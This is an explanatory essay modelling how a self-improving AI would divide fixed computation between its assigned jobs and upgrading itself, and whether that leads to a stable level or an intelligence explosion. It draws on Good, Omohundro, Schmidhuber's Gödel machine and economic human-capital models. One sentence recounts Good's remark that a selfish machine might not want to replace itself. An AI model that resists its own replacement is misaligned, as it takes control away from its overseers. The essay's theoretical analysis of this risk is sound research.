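# How Much Computation a Self-Improving AI Would Spend on Its Own Intelligence, and Whether the Result Is an Equilibrium or an Explosion

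## What is being divided, and what it would mean to settle

A self-improving AI is a computer system that can change its own program, retrain itself or build a replacement that does the same work better. Writers have mostly asked whether each improvement would speed up the next, and so carry such a system far past human ability. But improvement takes computation that the system could otherwise use for the work it exists to do. The prior question is how it would divide its computation between the two, and whether that division leads to a steady state or to runaway growth.

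A hypothetical machine has a thousand computers and no way to get more. Jobs arrive in a queue: programs to debug, proofs to check, letters to translate. When every computer works on these jobs, the machine finishes 1,000 a day. It also has a self-improvement module, which chooses, makes and installs changes to the system. The module runs on the same computers, so it takes computing time away from jobs. If it uses a fifth of the computers, the machine finishes 800 jobs a day, and it gets back to 1,000 only when the changes have made it a quarter more capable. The fraction of the computers that goes to the module is the improvement share, s, which here is 0.2.

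Companies that develop AI make a similar division on a larger scale. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI development that divides all of a company's compute (its supply of computing power) between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same division, in a scenario that assumes half the compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and the rest to customers.

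### Good's argument and the step it omits

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known account of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this argument depends on each system building a successor that is better at building than it was. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to produce a better version or successor, which then does the same. Ord applies the term even where people still do nearly all the work, while other writers reserve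 it for research that no longer needs people.

If a machine can design a better machine, what happens next depends on how much effort it puts into design and what that effort yields. An ultraintelligent machine might spend all its time on its owners' tasks and design nothing, or spend all its time on design and find that each advance takes more work than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the yield may be limited by ideas becoming harder to find or by a shortage of some input such as data or human labour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier placed Good's passage under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", a fairly good name for the quantity missing from Good's argument.

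Less has been written about how much effort a machine would put into improving itself. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This addresses whether the machine would be willing to make improvements, but not how much effort it would spend on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), also leaves to future research how a developer would divide its compute among training, experiments and running automated researchers.

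### The basic equation

One equation holds both missing quantities:

dI/dt = k·s·I^r

I is capability, the work the machine could do in a day with all its computers on the queue. It starts at 1, so I = 2 means 2,000 jobs a day. The left side, dI/dt, is the rate at which capability rises. The machine finishes only (1 − s)·I of work a day, because the module uses the rest of the computers.

The constant k is improvement productivity, or how fast capability would rise at the start if the machine did nothing except improve itself. If k is 0.5 a month and a fifth of the computers work on improvement, capability initially rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent, a month.

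The outcome then depends on the returns exponent, r. Each doubling of capability multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r. That is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 4 if r is 2. Economists call such an exponent an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. When r is below one, a more capable machine improves faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate falls. That rate stays constant when r is one and rises when r is above one.

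| r | Possible jobs a day after 5 months | After 9 months | After 20 months | Monthly growth rate at month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,563 | 2,103 | 4,000 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 1,649 | 2,460 | 7,389 | 10% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10,000 | none: infinite at month 10 | 100% |

After five months the top two rows differ by about 5 per cent, so an observer with a noisy measure of capability would struggle to tell them apart. Researchers disagree about why r might be high or low, which is an empirical question.

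If the share s is held constant, it affects only how fast growth happens, while r determines the shape of the growth curve. When r is above one, the solution reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)·k·s) months. For r = 2, that is ten months at a share of 0.2, five months at 0.4 and a hundred months at 0.02. When r is one or less, the solution never reaches infinity, whatever the share.

Changing the share as the machine grows can also alter the shape of its growth. The machine can hold back an explosion by spending less on itself, but it cannot keep one going indefinitely by spending more. Suppose r is 2 and the machine cuts its share as its capability rises, to a tenth when capability has doubled and a twentieth when it has doubled again. Then it grows at a steady 10 per cent a month and never explodes. If r is 0.5, the machine can keep growth at 10 per cent by raising its share, but the share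 reaches 1 by the time it is 25 times as capable as it was at the start. That leaves no computation for jobs, and growth slows anyway.

The equation simplifies in at least two ways that matter here. First, it makes the speed of improvement proportional to the share, so doubling the research compute doubles the speed. In the calibration used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it takes four times the research compute to double the pace at a given level of capability. Second, the equation keeps r constant, while Cunningham and colleagues expect the corresponding elasticity to change as bottlenecks appear, so growth could accelerate for a while before the acceleration fades.

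It also matters that the stock of computers is fixed, because improvement depends on the amount of computation, not the fraction. If the stock grows, a small share later can equal a large share now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a case in which a lab that starts its research late follows the same path as an earlier lab, delayed by the same number of months, while using a smaller share of compute. If compute doubles every six months, a year's delay cuts the necessary share from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

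### Exponential, faster than exponential, singular

Growth is exponential when capability multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, as in the middle row of the table. It is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate rises without limit. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which capability in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

In the basic equation, any constant r above one gives singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. If capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on without limit, it multiplies by about 67 in ten months and about 730,000 in twenty, but it never becomes infinite. He gets a similar result by replacing I^r with I·log(I), a form that could arise if each automated researcher became slightly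 more productive as the number of its colleagues grew. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, but remains finite at every date.

Definitions of an "intelligence explosion" differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli defines an explosion as self-sustaining acceleration, and notes that the two conditions coincide in his model. The broader definition is more convenient for a question about equilibrium. Under it, an intelligence explosion is growth in capability whose rate keeps rising because the system improves itself. Both papers hold outside inputs such as human labour fixed in their definitions, since an owner who keeps delivering more computers could make growth accelerate without the module's help.

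Good used "explosive" more loosely in 1962. A note to his essay explains the word as meaning far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and a machine with r below one could meet that standard. If k were ten times as large as in the table, a machine with r = 0.5 would become 49 times as capable within a year, even though its percentage growth rate would fall throughout. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The usual view is that singular growth can describe a period of improvement well, perhaps a very large improvement, before some limit makes the model wrong.

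### Three things that could settle

An equilibrium could mean that the share of computation a self-improving AI spends on improvement settles, that its capability settles, or that the rate at which its capability grows settles. The share and the growth rate can be constant while capability is not. With s fixed at 0.2 and r at 1, for example, capability doubles about every seven months forever.

A stable equilibrium is a value to which the system returns after a small disturbance, so a value can be constant without being stable. Suppose the owners switch the module off, so that s is zero and capability stays at 1, and then a corrupted file destroys a tenth of that capability. Capability then stays at 0.9 because nothing restores it to 1.

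For a stable level, something has to push back. Ord's example is the logistic equation, which takes the exponential case and subtracts a term that is negligible at first and grows with the square of capability:

dI/dt = k·s·I − k·s·I²/K

K is the height of the plateau. With the same k and s as before and K = 10, a machine that drops to 9 gains 0.09 a month and one that rises to 11 loses 0.11, so both move back toward 10. The subtracted term might stand for a shortage of improvements left to make, or for the difficulty of running an ever larger and more complicated system. Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence and thought it "odds on" that there was none. The basic equation has no ceiling either. With any positive constant share, the level keeps rising, even when r is below one and growth slows. The machine in the top row of the table reaches 121,000 jobs a day after 200 months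 and is still improving.

The growth rate in the basic equation is k·s·I^(r−1), which is constant only when r is exactly one. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge. At r = 0.99 the rate slowly decays, and at r = 1.01 it slowly rises towards a singularity about 83 years away. A more robust steady growth rate is possible if r is below one and the number of computers grows for outside reasons. For example, suppose the number of computers doubles every year, r is 0.5, and I now stands for work per computer. Capability then tends towards doubling every six months. If a setback puts capability behind that path, its percentage growth rises until it catches up. This stable rate depends on the supply of new computers.

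Whether the module's share is stable depends on the machine's rule for dividing its computers. Suppose a fault keeps the module at 30 per cent of the computers for a week instead of its usual 20. The share is stable if the rule then brings it back to 20. It is unstable if the extra upgrades from that week make further upgrades look more worthwhile, so that the share rises to 31 per cent, then 35. We can't work out which will happen from the basic equation, because the share, s, is an input to it.

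### What counts as improving oneself

Rewriting its own code is the simplest way for an AI to improve itself. Ord's list of feedback loops also includes an AI that adjusts its own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), one that makes training the next model cheaper or better, and one that designs faster chips. All of these belong in the improvement share, whether the result is an altered version of the old machine or a new machine that takes over its queue. The owners of the queue need not care which it is, though Good's selfish machine might.

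Buying hardware is harder to classify as work or self-improvement. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes an AI that divides its effort between improving its algorithms and earning money to buy computers. A paid job can also make such an AI more capable, so the line between work and self-improvement becomes partly a matter of convention. The simplest convention is to count the job as work and the purchase as a use of the earnings. This problem doesn't arise for the machine with a thousand computers and no way to get more.

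Measuring capability as work per day puts the work given up for improvement and the work gained from it in the same unit, so 200 jobs forgone today can be compared with the extra jobs done next month. But it also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that, by this measure, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks an AI can do at all from how much it gets done per unit of compute. Ord similarly objects that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion" and has little to do with intelligence.

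Using one number for two kinds of skill creates a further difficulty. The I on the right of the equation is skill at making improvements, while the owners care about skill at the jobs in the queue. Cunningham and colleagues allow for an AI whose narrow ability to optimise AI research grows faster than its broader usefulness. Such an AI could become very good at speeding up its own code and still translate letters no better than before.

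## How a self-improvement module could weigh upgrades against work

The simplest way to set the improvement share is a marginal rule, which assigns the next unit of computation to whatever adds most to the goal. For the machine with a thousand computers, the goal is finished jobs. An hour on the queue finishes jobs today, while an hour on an upgrade only helps with later jobs.

### One upgrade and a deadline

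Suppose the machine has 100 days left before its owners switch it off. One upgrade would occupy all its computers for five days and make it 10 per cent faster afterwards. If the machine skips the upgrade, it finishes 100,000 jobs. If it upgrades first, it works for 95 days at 1,100 jobs a day and finishes 104,500.

More generally, an upgrade that takes d days and raises speed by a fraction g pays only if

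N > d(1 + g)/g

where N is the number of days left. The condition comes from comparing (N − d)(1 + g), the output with the upgrade, with N, the output without it. The threshold is the same if the machine faces a fixed pile of jobs instead of a deadline. N is then the number of days the pile would take at the present speed.

| Gain in speed from a five-day upgrade | Days of work that must remain |
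|---|---|
| 30% | 22 |
| 10% | 55 |
| 5% | 105 |
| 1% | 505 |

After the 10 per cent upgrade, 95 days remain. If the next upgrade offers only 5 per cent, it would raise total output if more than 105 days remained, so the machine stops upgrading and works. Upgrading again would cut the total from 104,500 jobs to 103,950. The machine would still choose to work, though by a narrow margin, if the first upgrade also sped up the module. The second upgrade would then take about four and a half days, and the machine would need 95.5 days remaining to gain from it, half a day more than it has.

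The machine stops after one upgrade because the gains shrink quickly. If every five-day upgrade made the machine another 10 per cent faster, it should keep upgrading until 55 days were left. It would spend 45 days on nine upgrades, reach 2.4 times its original speed and finish about 129,700 jobs.

Doubt about whether an upgrade will work lowers its expected gain. If the 10 per cent upgrade has an even chance of doing nothing, its expected gain is 5 per cent and the threshold rises from 55 days to 105. A machine with 100 days left should then skip the upgrade.

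### Balance between the parts

An upgrade like this is all or nothing, since half of it gives no extra speed. When computation can be divided into small amounts, the marginal rule determines what share each use gets. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived this for two programs that share a fixed amount of memory and run faster with more of it. Moving a unit of memory from the second program to the first cuts the total running time if it speeds up the first by more than it slows the second. At the best division, an extra unit would speed up either program by the same amount. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures match.

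He called the result the Resource Balance Principle and applied it widely. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) used the example of a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly bigger heart would help the body more than slightly bigger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space. He expected a self-improving system to begin by rebalancing itself until every part contributed equally at the margin. In the Stanford talk, he also applied the principle to the split between running code and working out how to run it better, which is close to the split between the queue and the module.

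Suppose that assigning y computers to the module for one day lets the machine finish 40√y extra jobs over the rest of its life, while each computer on the queue finishes one job a day. With 100 computers in the module, the machine gives up 100 jobs to gain 400, and moving one more computer from the queue would add about two jobs and lose one. With 900, it gives up 900 jobs to gain 1,200, but the last few computers each add only about two-thirds of a job. At 400, the machine gives up 400 jobs to gain 800, and one more computer would add about one job in either place. If the machine keeps moving computers to whichever use adds more jobs, it will reach 400 from either side, so an improvement share of 0.4 (400 of 1,000 computers) is a stable equilibrium.

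This depends on diminishing returns, which Omohundro took to be the general case. Suppose instead that y computers in the module bring in y²/500 extra jobs, so that each additional computer adds more than the last. Marginal returns are then equal at 250 computers, but this is the worst possible division, because the machine gives up 250 jobs to gain 125. If the machine starts with 200 computers in the module and moves them one at a time to wherever they add more jobs, it ends with none in the module. If it starts with 300, it ends with all thousand there. Equal marginal returns can therefore mark either a balance or a tipping point, and the principle alone isn't enough to tell which.

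Omohundro expected real systems to follow the principle because any departure from it would waste resources, and a self-improving system would find and remove that waste. This gives a system a reason to balance itself, though some imbalances could waste fewer resources than finding them would use. Balancing may also bring little improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that shifting resources between subsystems can raise performance but is unlikely to give the system a fundamentally more capable algorithm.

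### What a calculation is worth

Estimating d and g for the marginal rule also takes computation. In *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971), Good distinguished Type I rationality, which means choosing the action with the highest expected benefit, from Type II rationality, which also takes into account the effort of working out what that action is. Under Type II rationality, it can be rational to choose an inferior upgrade if finding a better one would take too long.

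*Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, turns this idea into a quantity that a program could estimate. It treats each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the program's eventual choice, minus the loss caused by the delay.

A test can change the decision about the doubtful upgrade, which has an even chance of raising output by 10 per cent and an even chance of doing nothing. With 100 days left and no test, the machine does best to ignore the upgrade and finish 100,000 jobs. Suppose a one-day test would reveal whether the upgrade works. Half the time it does, and the machine upgrades and finishes 103,400 jobs (94 days at 1,100 a day). The other half of the time the machine skips the upgrade and finishes 99,000. The average is 101,200, so the test gains 1,200 jobs on average, even after the day it takes.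 A test longer than about two days would not be worth running.

With 30 days left, running the test would only waste time. Even a guaranteed gain of 10 per cent needs 55 days to break even, so the machine would reject the upgrade whatever the result.

Eric Horvitz, another computer scientist, had worked since the late 1980s on programs that can give a usable answer early and a better one if they run longer. Some of his examples came from emergency medicine, where a patient may get worse while the program runs. Such a program should stop when the harm from another second's delay would outweigh the improvement in the decision. The same tradeoff applies to how long a self-improvement module should look for upgrades, since jobs go unfinished while it searches.

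### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to run the test also takes computation, and so does deciding how carefully to decide. Omohundro argued that this regress "bottoms out", because at some point acting has a higher expected benefit than thinking further about acting. That is a good argument that a best stopping point exists, but it doesn't show how the machine could find that point without using more computation.

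Finding the exact best stopping point can take a great deal of computation. Yampolskiy cites proofs by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that dividing thinking time between several problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A related problem, in which an agent chooses a limited number of computations to find out what situation it is in, is harder still. But these results concern exact answers and the hardest cases. A rough answer is often enough, because less is at stake at each level of the regress. The one-day test is worth 1,200 jobs, while using all thousand computers for a minute displaces less than one job, so the machine can quickly estimate whether to test without first working out whether the estimate is worth making.

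Russell and Wefald stopped the regress by estimating the value of one computation at a time, as if the program would act immediately afterwards. The estimate takes little computation, but it misses computations that are useful only in combination. Upgrades can also be useful only in combination. Suppose that with 100 days left, a five-day upgrade would raise a machine's speed by only 1 per cent but would make possible another five-day upgrade worth 30 per cent. A machine that considers only the next upgrade rejects the first, which would need 505 days to make up for the lost work, and finishes 100,000 jobs. If it made both, it would finish about 118,200.

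Another solution is to limit planning to a fixed share of the computation. If the limit is 1 per cent, planning can't take more than one day out of 100. Omohundro describes a similar algorithm by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It alternates between running the best method found so far and searching for a proof that another method is better, with almost all the time going to running the best one. On large enough problems it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method there is, but this guarantee leaves out fixed delays that can be enormous. A fixed limit also ignores how much the machine could gain from planning, so 1 per cent may be too much for a machine with nothing left to improve and too little for one with years of work ahead.

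A machine can also learn from its own record. Omohundro proposed that a self-improving system use machine learning to estimate how well different algorithms will perform. If past upgrades expected to yield 10 per cent gains had averaged 6 per cent, the machine would make another only if at least 88 days of work remained, instead of 55. But later upgrades may not resemble earlier ones. If the record came from a time when improvements were easy to find, the machine would overestimate the benefit of the next one.

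### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) answers the regress by requiring proof instead of estimates. It describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worth more than continuing without it. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The program starts with two parts. One acts on the world and earns reward, and the other searches for proofs. The first can be an ordinary learning method. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* gives the example of Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring. Both parts belong to the same program, so a later rewrite can replace either one or change how the machine divides its time between acting and searching.

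The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the starting program and the goal. In Schmidhuber's standard version, the goal is to maximize the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The calculation accounts for the resources used by all computing, including the proof search. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. It gives each program running time in proportion to a probability set in advance, then doubles the total time and repeats the process.

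Any of these short programs may propose replacement code, which must come with a proof that switching to it at a stated time would bring more expected reward than keeping the current code. Once the machine has such a proof, it checks that enough time remains before the switch, waits until the stated time and runs the replacement. The replacement may then rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

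Before installing an upgrade, the machine has to prove that installing it now beats leaving the program as it is and continuing to search. A 10 per cent improvement over the present code isn't enough by itself, because the search might later find something better. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal. The same proof also takes account of how the change would affect later changes. As a result, what he calls "all possible 'meta-levels'" collapse into one, and the machine doesn't need a separate procedure for deciding how long to deliberate.

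One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how this can favour work over preparation. He imagines a machine whose starting method needs a very long set-up phase before it does anything useful, in a world where the best possible policy is to press a lever repeatedly. If the axioms allow a short proof that pressing the lever yields more reward, the machine abandons its set-up and starts pressing.

The goal covers the machine's whole remaining life, so it includes the time lost to an upgrade. In a plain-language account for Serious Science, Schmidhuber describes a useful rewrite as one after which the machine gets "more reward per time than before". A five-day upgrade with ten days left would pass if that were the only test, because the machine would be faster afterwards, but it fails the formal version, which includes the five lost days.

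The optimality claim applies only to the moment of switching and is relative to the axioms and the starting proof searcher. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is a good one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and that for some environments and goals it could never prove that any change was worthwhile. In those cases it would always keep its starting program, even if that program was poor.

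Proofs that do exist may also take too long to find. In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's search, a proof-writing program's share of the running time falls with every instruction it contains. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions gets one step in every 10^20. At a billion steps a second, that is one step every 3,200 years. Schmidhuber answers that an early rewrite can speed up the search itself, and that the machine only has to prove a change is better than no change, not calculate exactly how much it is worth. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time the change takes. Yampolskiy nevertheless judges this kind of exhaustive search infeasible in practice.

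Yampolskiy also lists two logical obstacles to self-improvement in general. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine may be unable to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. The other obstacle is the procrastination paradox. If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, a machine may put it off every day and never make it.

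Procrastination is less of a danger for a machine with a queue and a deadline. With 100 days left, delaying the reliable 10 per cent upgrade by a day means 100 fewer jobs get done, so the machine does better to upgrade now. Schmidhuber describes a version of the Gödel machine that makes a change as soon as it has proved that the change would not make things worse, which deals with exact ties. Neither the deadline nor this rule helps with the problem of trusting a successor.

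### Whether more intelligence is worth its cost

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts that tendency. Alexander Kruel, in his essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (about 2011), disputed that improvement is always worth pursuing. Kruel argued that if each gain in intelligence takes far more computation and time than it returns, a perfectly rational agent might do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has, or to use its resources on something else that helps, such as better sensors.

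Kruel expected poor returns because he thought major advances depend on discoveries that nobody can plan for. He compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may be even further away, and an intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery.

Kruel claims, in effect, that d is large and g is small: upgrades take a long time and improve the machine only slightly. An upgrade that took 50 days and gave 1 per cent would be worthwhile only if the machine had nearly 14 years of work left, and few machines could expect to run unchanged for so long. Kruel estimated neither quantity, and wrote that "we simply don't know" whether intelligence quickly reaches diminishing returns. His argument therefore shows that a rational machine might decline to improve itself, but not that it probably would.

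One of several replies from readers of the essay was that the value of an improvement depends on what it controls. Suppose a cleverer control program takes a kilowatt to run and makes whatever it controls 5 per cent more efficient. A robot vacuum cleaner that draws 30 watts would save only 1.5 watts, so the program would waste power. A power station that produces a gigawatt would gain 50 megawatts, 50,000 times what the program uses. This is a strong reply to any general claim that more intelligence isn't worth the computation it takes, though it leaves open how often an AI will control something on the scale of a power station.

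Another reader pointed out that a design can spread to any number of copies. Suppose ten machines each have their own queue, and one of them makes the five-day, 5 per cent upgrade and passes it to the rest without delaying their work. The upgrade is then worth making if more than 15 days remain, compared with 105 for a single machine. In general, when M machines share an upgrade, g in the formula becomes M × g.

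Copying an upgrade spreads the computation spent discovering it across many machines, but each copy still needs computation to run. A reader defending Kruel's side argued that only a few species have become highly intelligent, which suggests that intelligence takes a lot of resources to run and is seldom worth it. The opposing reader answered that natural selection favours reproduction rather than intelligence. The evidence from evolution is weak, as the first reader admitted, but the computation needed to run an upgrade matters regardless. If an upgrade lets a machine complete 10 per cent more jobs with each pass through the queue but makes every pass take 12 per cent more computation, the machine finishes about 2 per cent fewer jobs a day, however many copies use the upgrade and however long they run.

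Another reply was that progress needn't wait for great discoveries, because a machine could run faster and get through more trial and error. Extra hardware would speed it up, but a machine with a fixed set of computers would first have to find more efficient software, and Kruel's doubt applies to that search too.

The reader who raised running costs also gave an early, brief statement of the idea that self-improvement would reach an equilibrium. This reader wrote that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make itself only as intelligent as it estimated was best for making them. Kruel's essay also uses the word "equilibrium", but for a specialised program that has become as good as it can be at its single task.

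The best level of intelligence for making paperclips, or for clearing a queue, could still be very high. Suppose the machine has 1,000 days instead of 100, and can always spend five days on another upgrade that makes it 10 per cent faster. It should still stop upgrading 55 days before the end. By then it would have made 189 upgrades and be about 67 million times as fast as when it started.

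## The best division over time, and why a steady share does not mean steady intelligence

The machine with 1,000 days ahead of it does best to make all its upgrades first and then work without a break. The basic equation, dI/dt = k·s·I^r, leads to the same pattern when the improvement share s is chosen at every moment to maximize total output, where output at each moment is (1 − s)·I. The unit for total output is the machine-month, the work that the original machine does in a month with every computer on the queue (about 30,000 jobs). The constants in the examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

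### Improve first, work last

Suppose the machine has a deadline, and late jobs count as much as early ones. If it stops work for a short time to improve itself, it loses output in proportion to I and gains capability in proportion to k·I^r. The extra capability then adds to output for all the time that remains. The gain exceeds the loss when

k·I^(r−1) × (time left) > 1

The first factor is the rate at which capability would grow if every computer worked on improvement. If that rate is 10 per cent a month, improvement is worthwhile while more than ten months remain. The threshold for single upgrades, d(1 + g)/g, gives the same rule when upgrades are very small, because it then approaches d/g, which is one divided by the growth rate.

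Gain and loss both rise in proportion to the number of computers moved, so if moving one computer to the module is worthwhile, moving all of them is too. The best plan is therefore to assign every computer to the module at first and none later. Control theorists call this a "bang-bang" plan, as a commenter pointed out under *Toy problem*, an online post about whether to increase production or use it. When r is one or less, the left side of the rule only falls over time, so the machine switches once.

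With r = 1, k = 0.5 a month and 24 months available, the best time to switch from self-improvement to other work is 2 months before the end. By then the machine is about 60,000 times as capable as it was originally, and it finishes about 120,000 machine-months of work, compared with 24 if it had never improved. Switching a month too early would lose 9 per cent of that output, and a month too late 18 per cent. With r = 0.5, the machine switches after 14.7 months, at 22 times its original capability, and finishes 203 machine-months of work. Diminishing returns therefore cut the improvement phase from 92 per cent of the available time to 61 per cent.

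When r is above one, the outcome depends heavily on the deadline. With r = 1.5 and k = 0.5, capability becomes infinite after four months of full effort. A machine with 3 months left should improve itself for 2 months and work for 1, which yields 4 machine-months of work instead of the 3 it would get by working the whole time. With 3.9 months left, it should improve itself for 3.8 months, and it then completes 40 machine-months of work in the last three days. With four months or more, total output has no upper limit, and we can no longer use the model to rank the plans.

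### Why people mix learning and earning

Economists solved a version of this problem for people. *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) models a worker who divides each period between earning and building skill, which raises later earnings. In one special case, skill grows in proportion to both the time spent on it and the skill already there, as in the basic equation with r = 1. The worker then learns full-time before earning full-time. At a zero interest rate, the worker switches exactly 1/k before the end, as the machine does. Interest of 5 per cent a month would move the machine's switch only from 2 to 2.1 months before the deadline.

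Ben-Porath rejected this case as a description of real lives, since many people learn and earn over the same years. He explained this overlap by diminishing returns within each period, which mean that each extra bit of skill takes more resources when a worker learns faster. A self-improvement module could have the same problem, because a hundred computers searching for upgrades at once may repeat some of each other's work. The calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also has diminishing returns, since doubling the pace takes four times the research compute.

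Suppose the equation is instead dI/dt = k·√(s·I), with k = 0.5 and 24 months as before. With τ months left, one more unit of capability is worth τ machine-months. To balance that value against the work given up, the module should use (k·τ/2)² units of capability, or the whole machine if the machine has less than that.

| Month | Improvement share | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100% | rises from 1 to 12.3 | 0 |
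| 12 | 58% | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 34% | 18.3 | 12 |
| 18 | 10% | 22.3 | 20 |
| 24 | 0% | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The machine now has a long period in which it both works and improves, as Ben-Porath's workers do. Its output is also a misleading measure of its capability. Between months 12 and 18, output triples but capability rises by only 44 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from computers returning to the queue. Ben-Porath warned that using people's earnings to track their productive capacity introduces the same bias.

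A falling share is equally hard to interpret. People learn quickly when young, then more slowly, then hardly at all. This could be because learning gets harder, but *On the mechanics of economic development* (Lucas, 1988) points out that it could instead be because a lifetime is finite, so new skill has fewer years in which to be useful. An AI's falling improvement share is ambiguous in the same way. The machine with r = 1 cuts its share to zero two months before the deadline, although improvement is no harder then than on the first day.

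### Without a deadline

A machine with no deadline needs some other reason to start work. One possible reason is a discount rate, ρ, the rate at which a job loses value as its completion is delayed. The owners may discount later work because they are impatient or because they expect the machine to stop without warning. A constant 5 per cent monthly risk of permanent shutdown has the same effect on expected output as a 5 per cent monthly discount rate. Another commenter on *Toy problem* recommended discounting as the simplest way to handle an uncertain end date.

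Return to the original equation, where r is below one. Raising capability by one unit costs I^(1−r)/k machine-months of work, and the unit then yields one machine-month every month for ever. The return is therefore k·I^(r−1) a month. It falls as the machine becomes more capable, and improvement should stop when it reaches ρ, at the level

I* = (k/ρ)^(1/(1−r))

With r = 0.5, k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, I* is 100. At that level, another unit takes 20 machine-months and yields one machine-month each month, a return of 5 per cent a month. The machine improves for three years until it reaches 100,000 jobs a day, then stops improving and spends all its time on jobs.

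The level is extremely sensitive to r. With the same k and ρ:

| r | Best level, as a multiple of the start | Months of full effort to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 180 |

All four rows are equilibria in the sense that the machine chooses to stop. But stopping at ten billion times its starting point would reassure few people who worry about an intelligence explosion. The process can have an equilibrium without staying modest, and whether it stays modest depends on the value of r, which researchers dispute.

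This equilibrium is also stable only from below. If a fault cuts capability from 100 to 90, the return on improvement rises above 5 per cent, and the module takes all the computers for about two months until capability is back at 100. If a lucky discovery lifts capability to 110, nothing brings it back down, and the machine continues to work at 110.

Diminishing returns within each period can instead keep the amount of effort steady while its share falls. Ben-Porath noted that, with an infinite horizon, a worker past the stage of full-time learning would add skill at a constant rate. In the square-root example, the module would always use 25 units of capability and add 2.5 units a month. Those 25 units are a quarter of the machine when capability is 100 and a tenth when it is 250, and the share keeps falling towards zero as capability rises for ever.

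### When capability decays

Capability may also wear away. Hardware fails, and a model's knowledge goes out of date as the jobs in the queue change. Ben-Porath included a similar rate of deterioration for human skill. If the machine loses capability at a rate δ, the equation becomes

dI/dt = k·s·I^r − δ·I

Keeping capability constant now requires some improvement. To hold it at I, the module needs a share of δ·I^(1−r)/k, which is 0.1√I when r = 0.5, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

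| Capability held at | Share needed for upkeep | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 40% | 9.6 |
| 44 | 67% | 14.8 |
| 64 | 80% | 12.8 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

Beyond a certain level, more intelligence means less output. At a level of 100, which was the best level when nothing decayed, upkeep takes all of the machine's capacity. Steady output is highest at about 44, and a perfectly patient owner would choose that level. An owner who discounts the future at 5 per cent a month should stop at 16. At that level, one more unit of capability takes 8 machine-months to build and adds 0.4 a month to output after its own upkeep, a return of 5 per cent a month.

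In general, the return after upkeep is k·I^(r−1) − (2 − r)·δ. Setting it equal to ρ gives the best level and the share that maintains it:

I* = (k/(ρ + (2 − r)·δ))^(1/(1−r))

s* = δ/(ρ + (2 − r)·δ)

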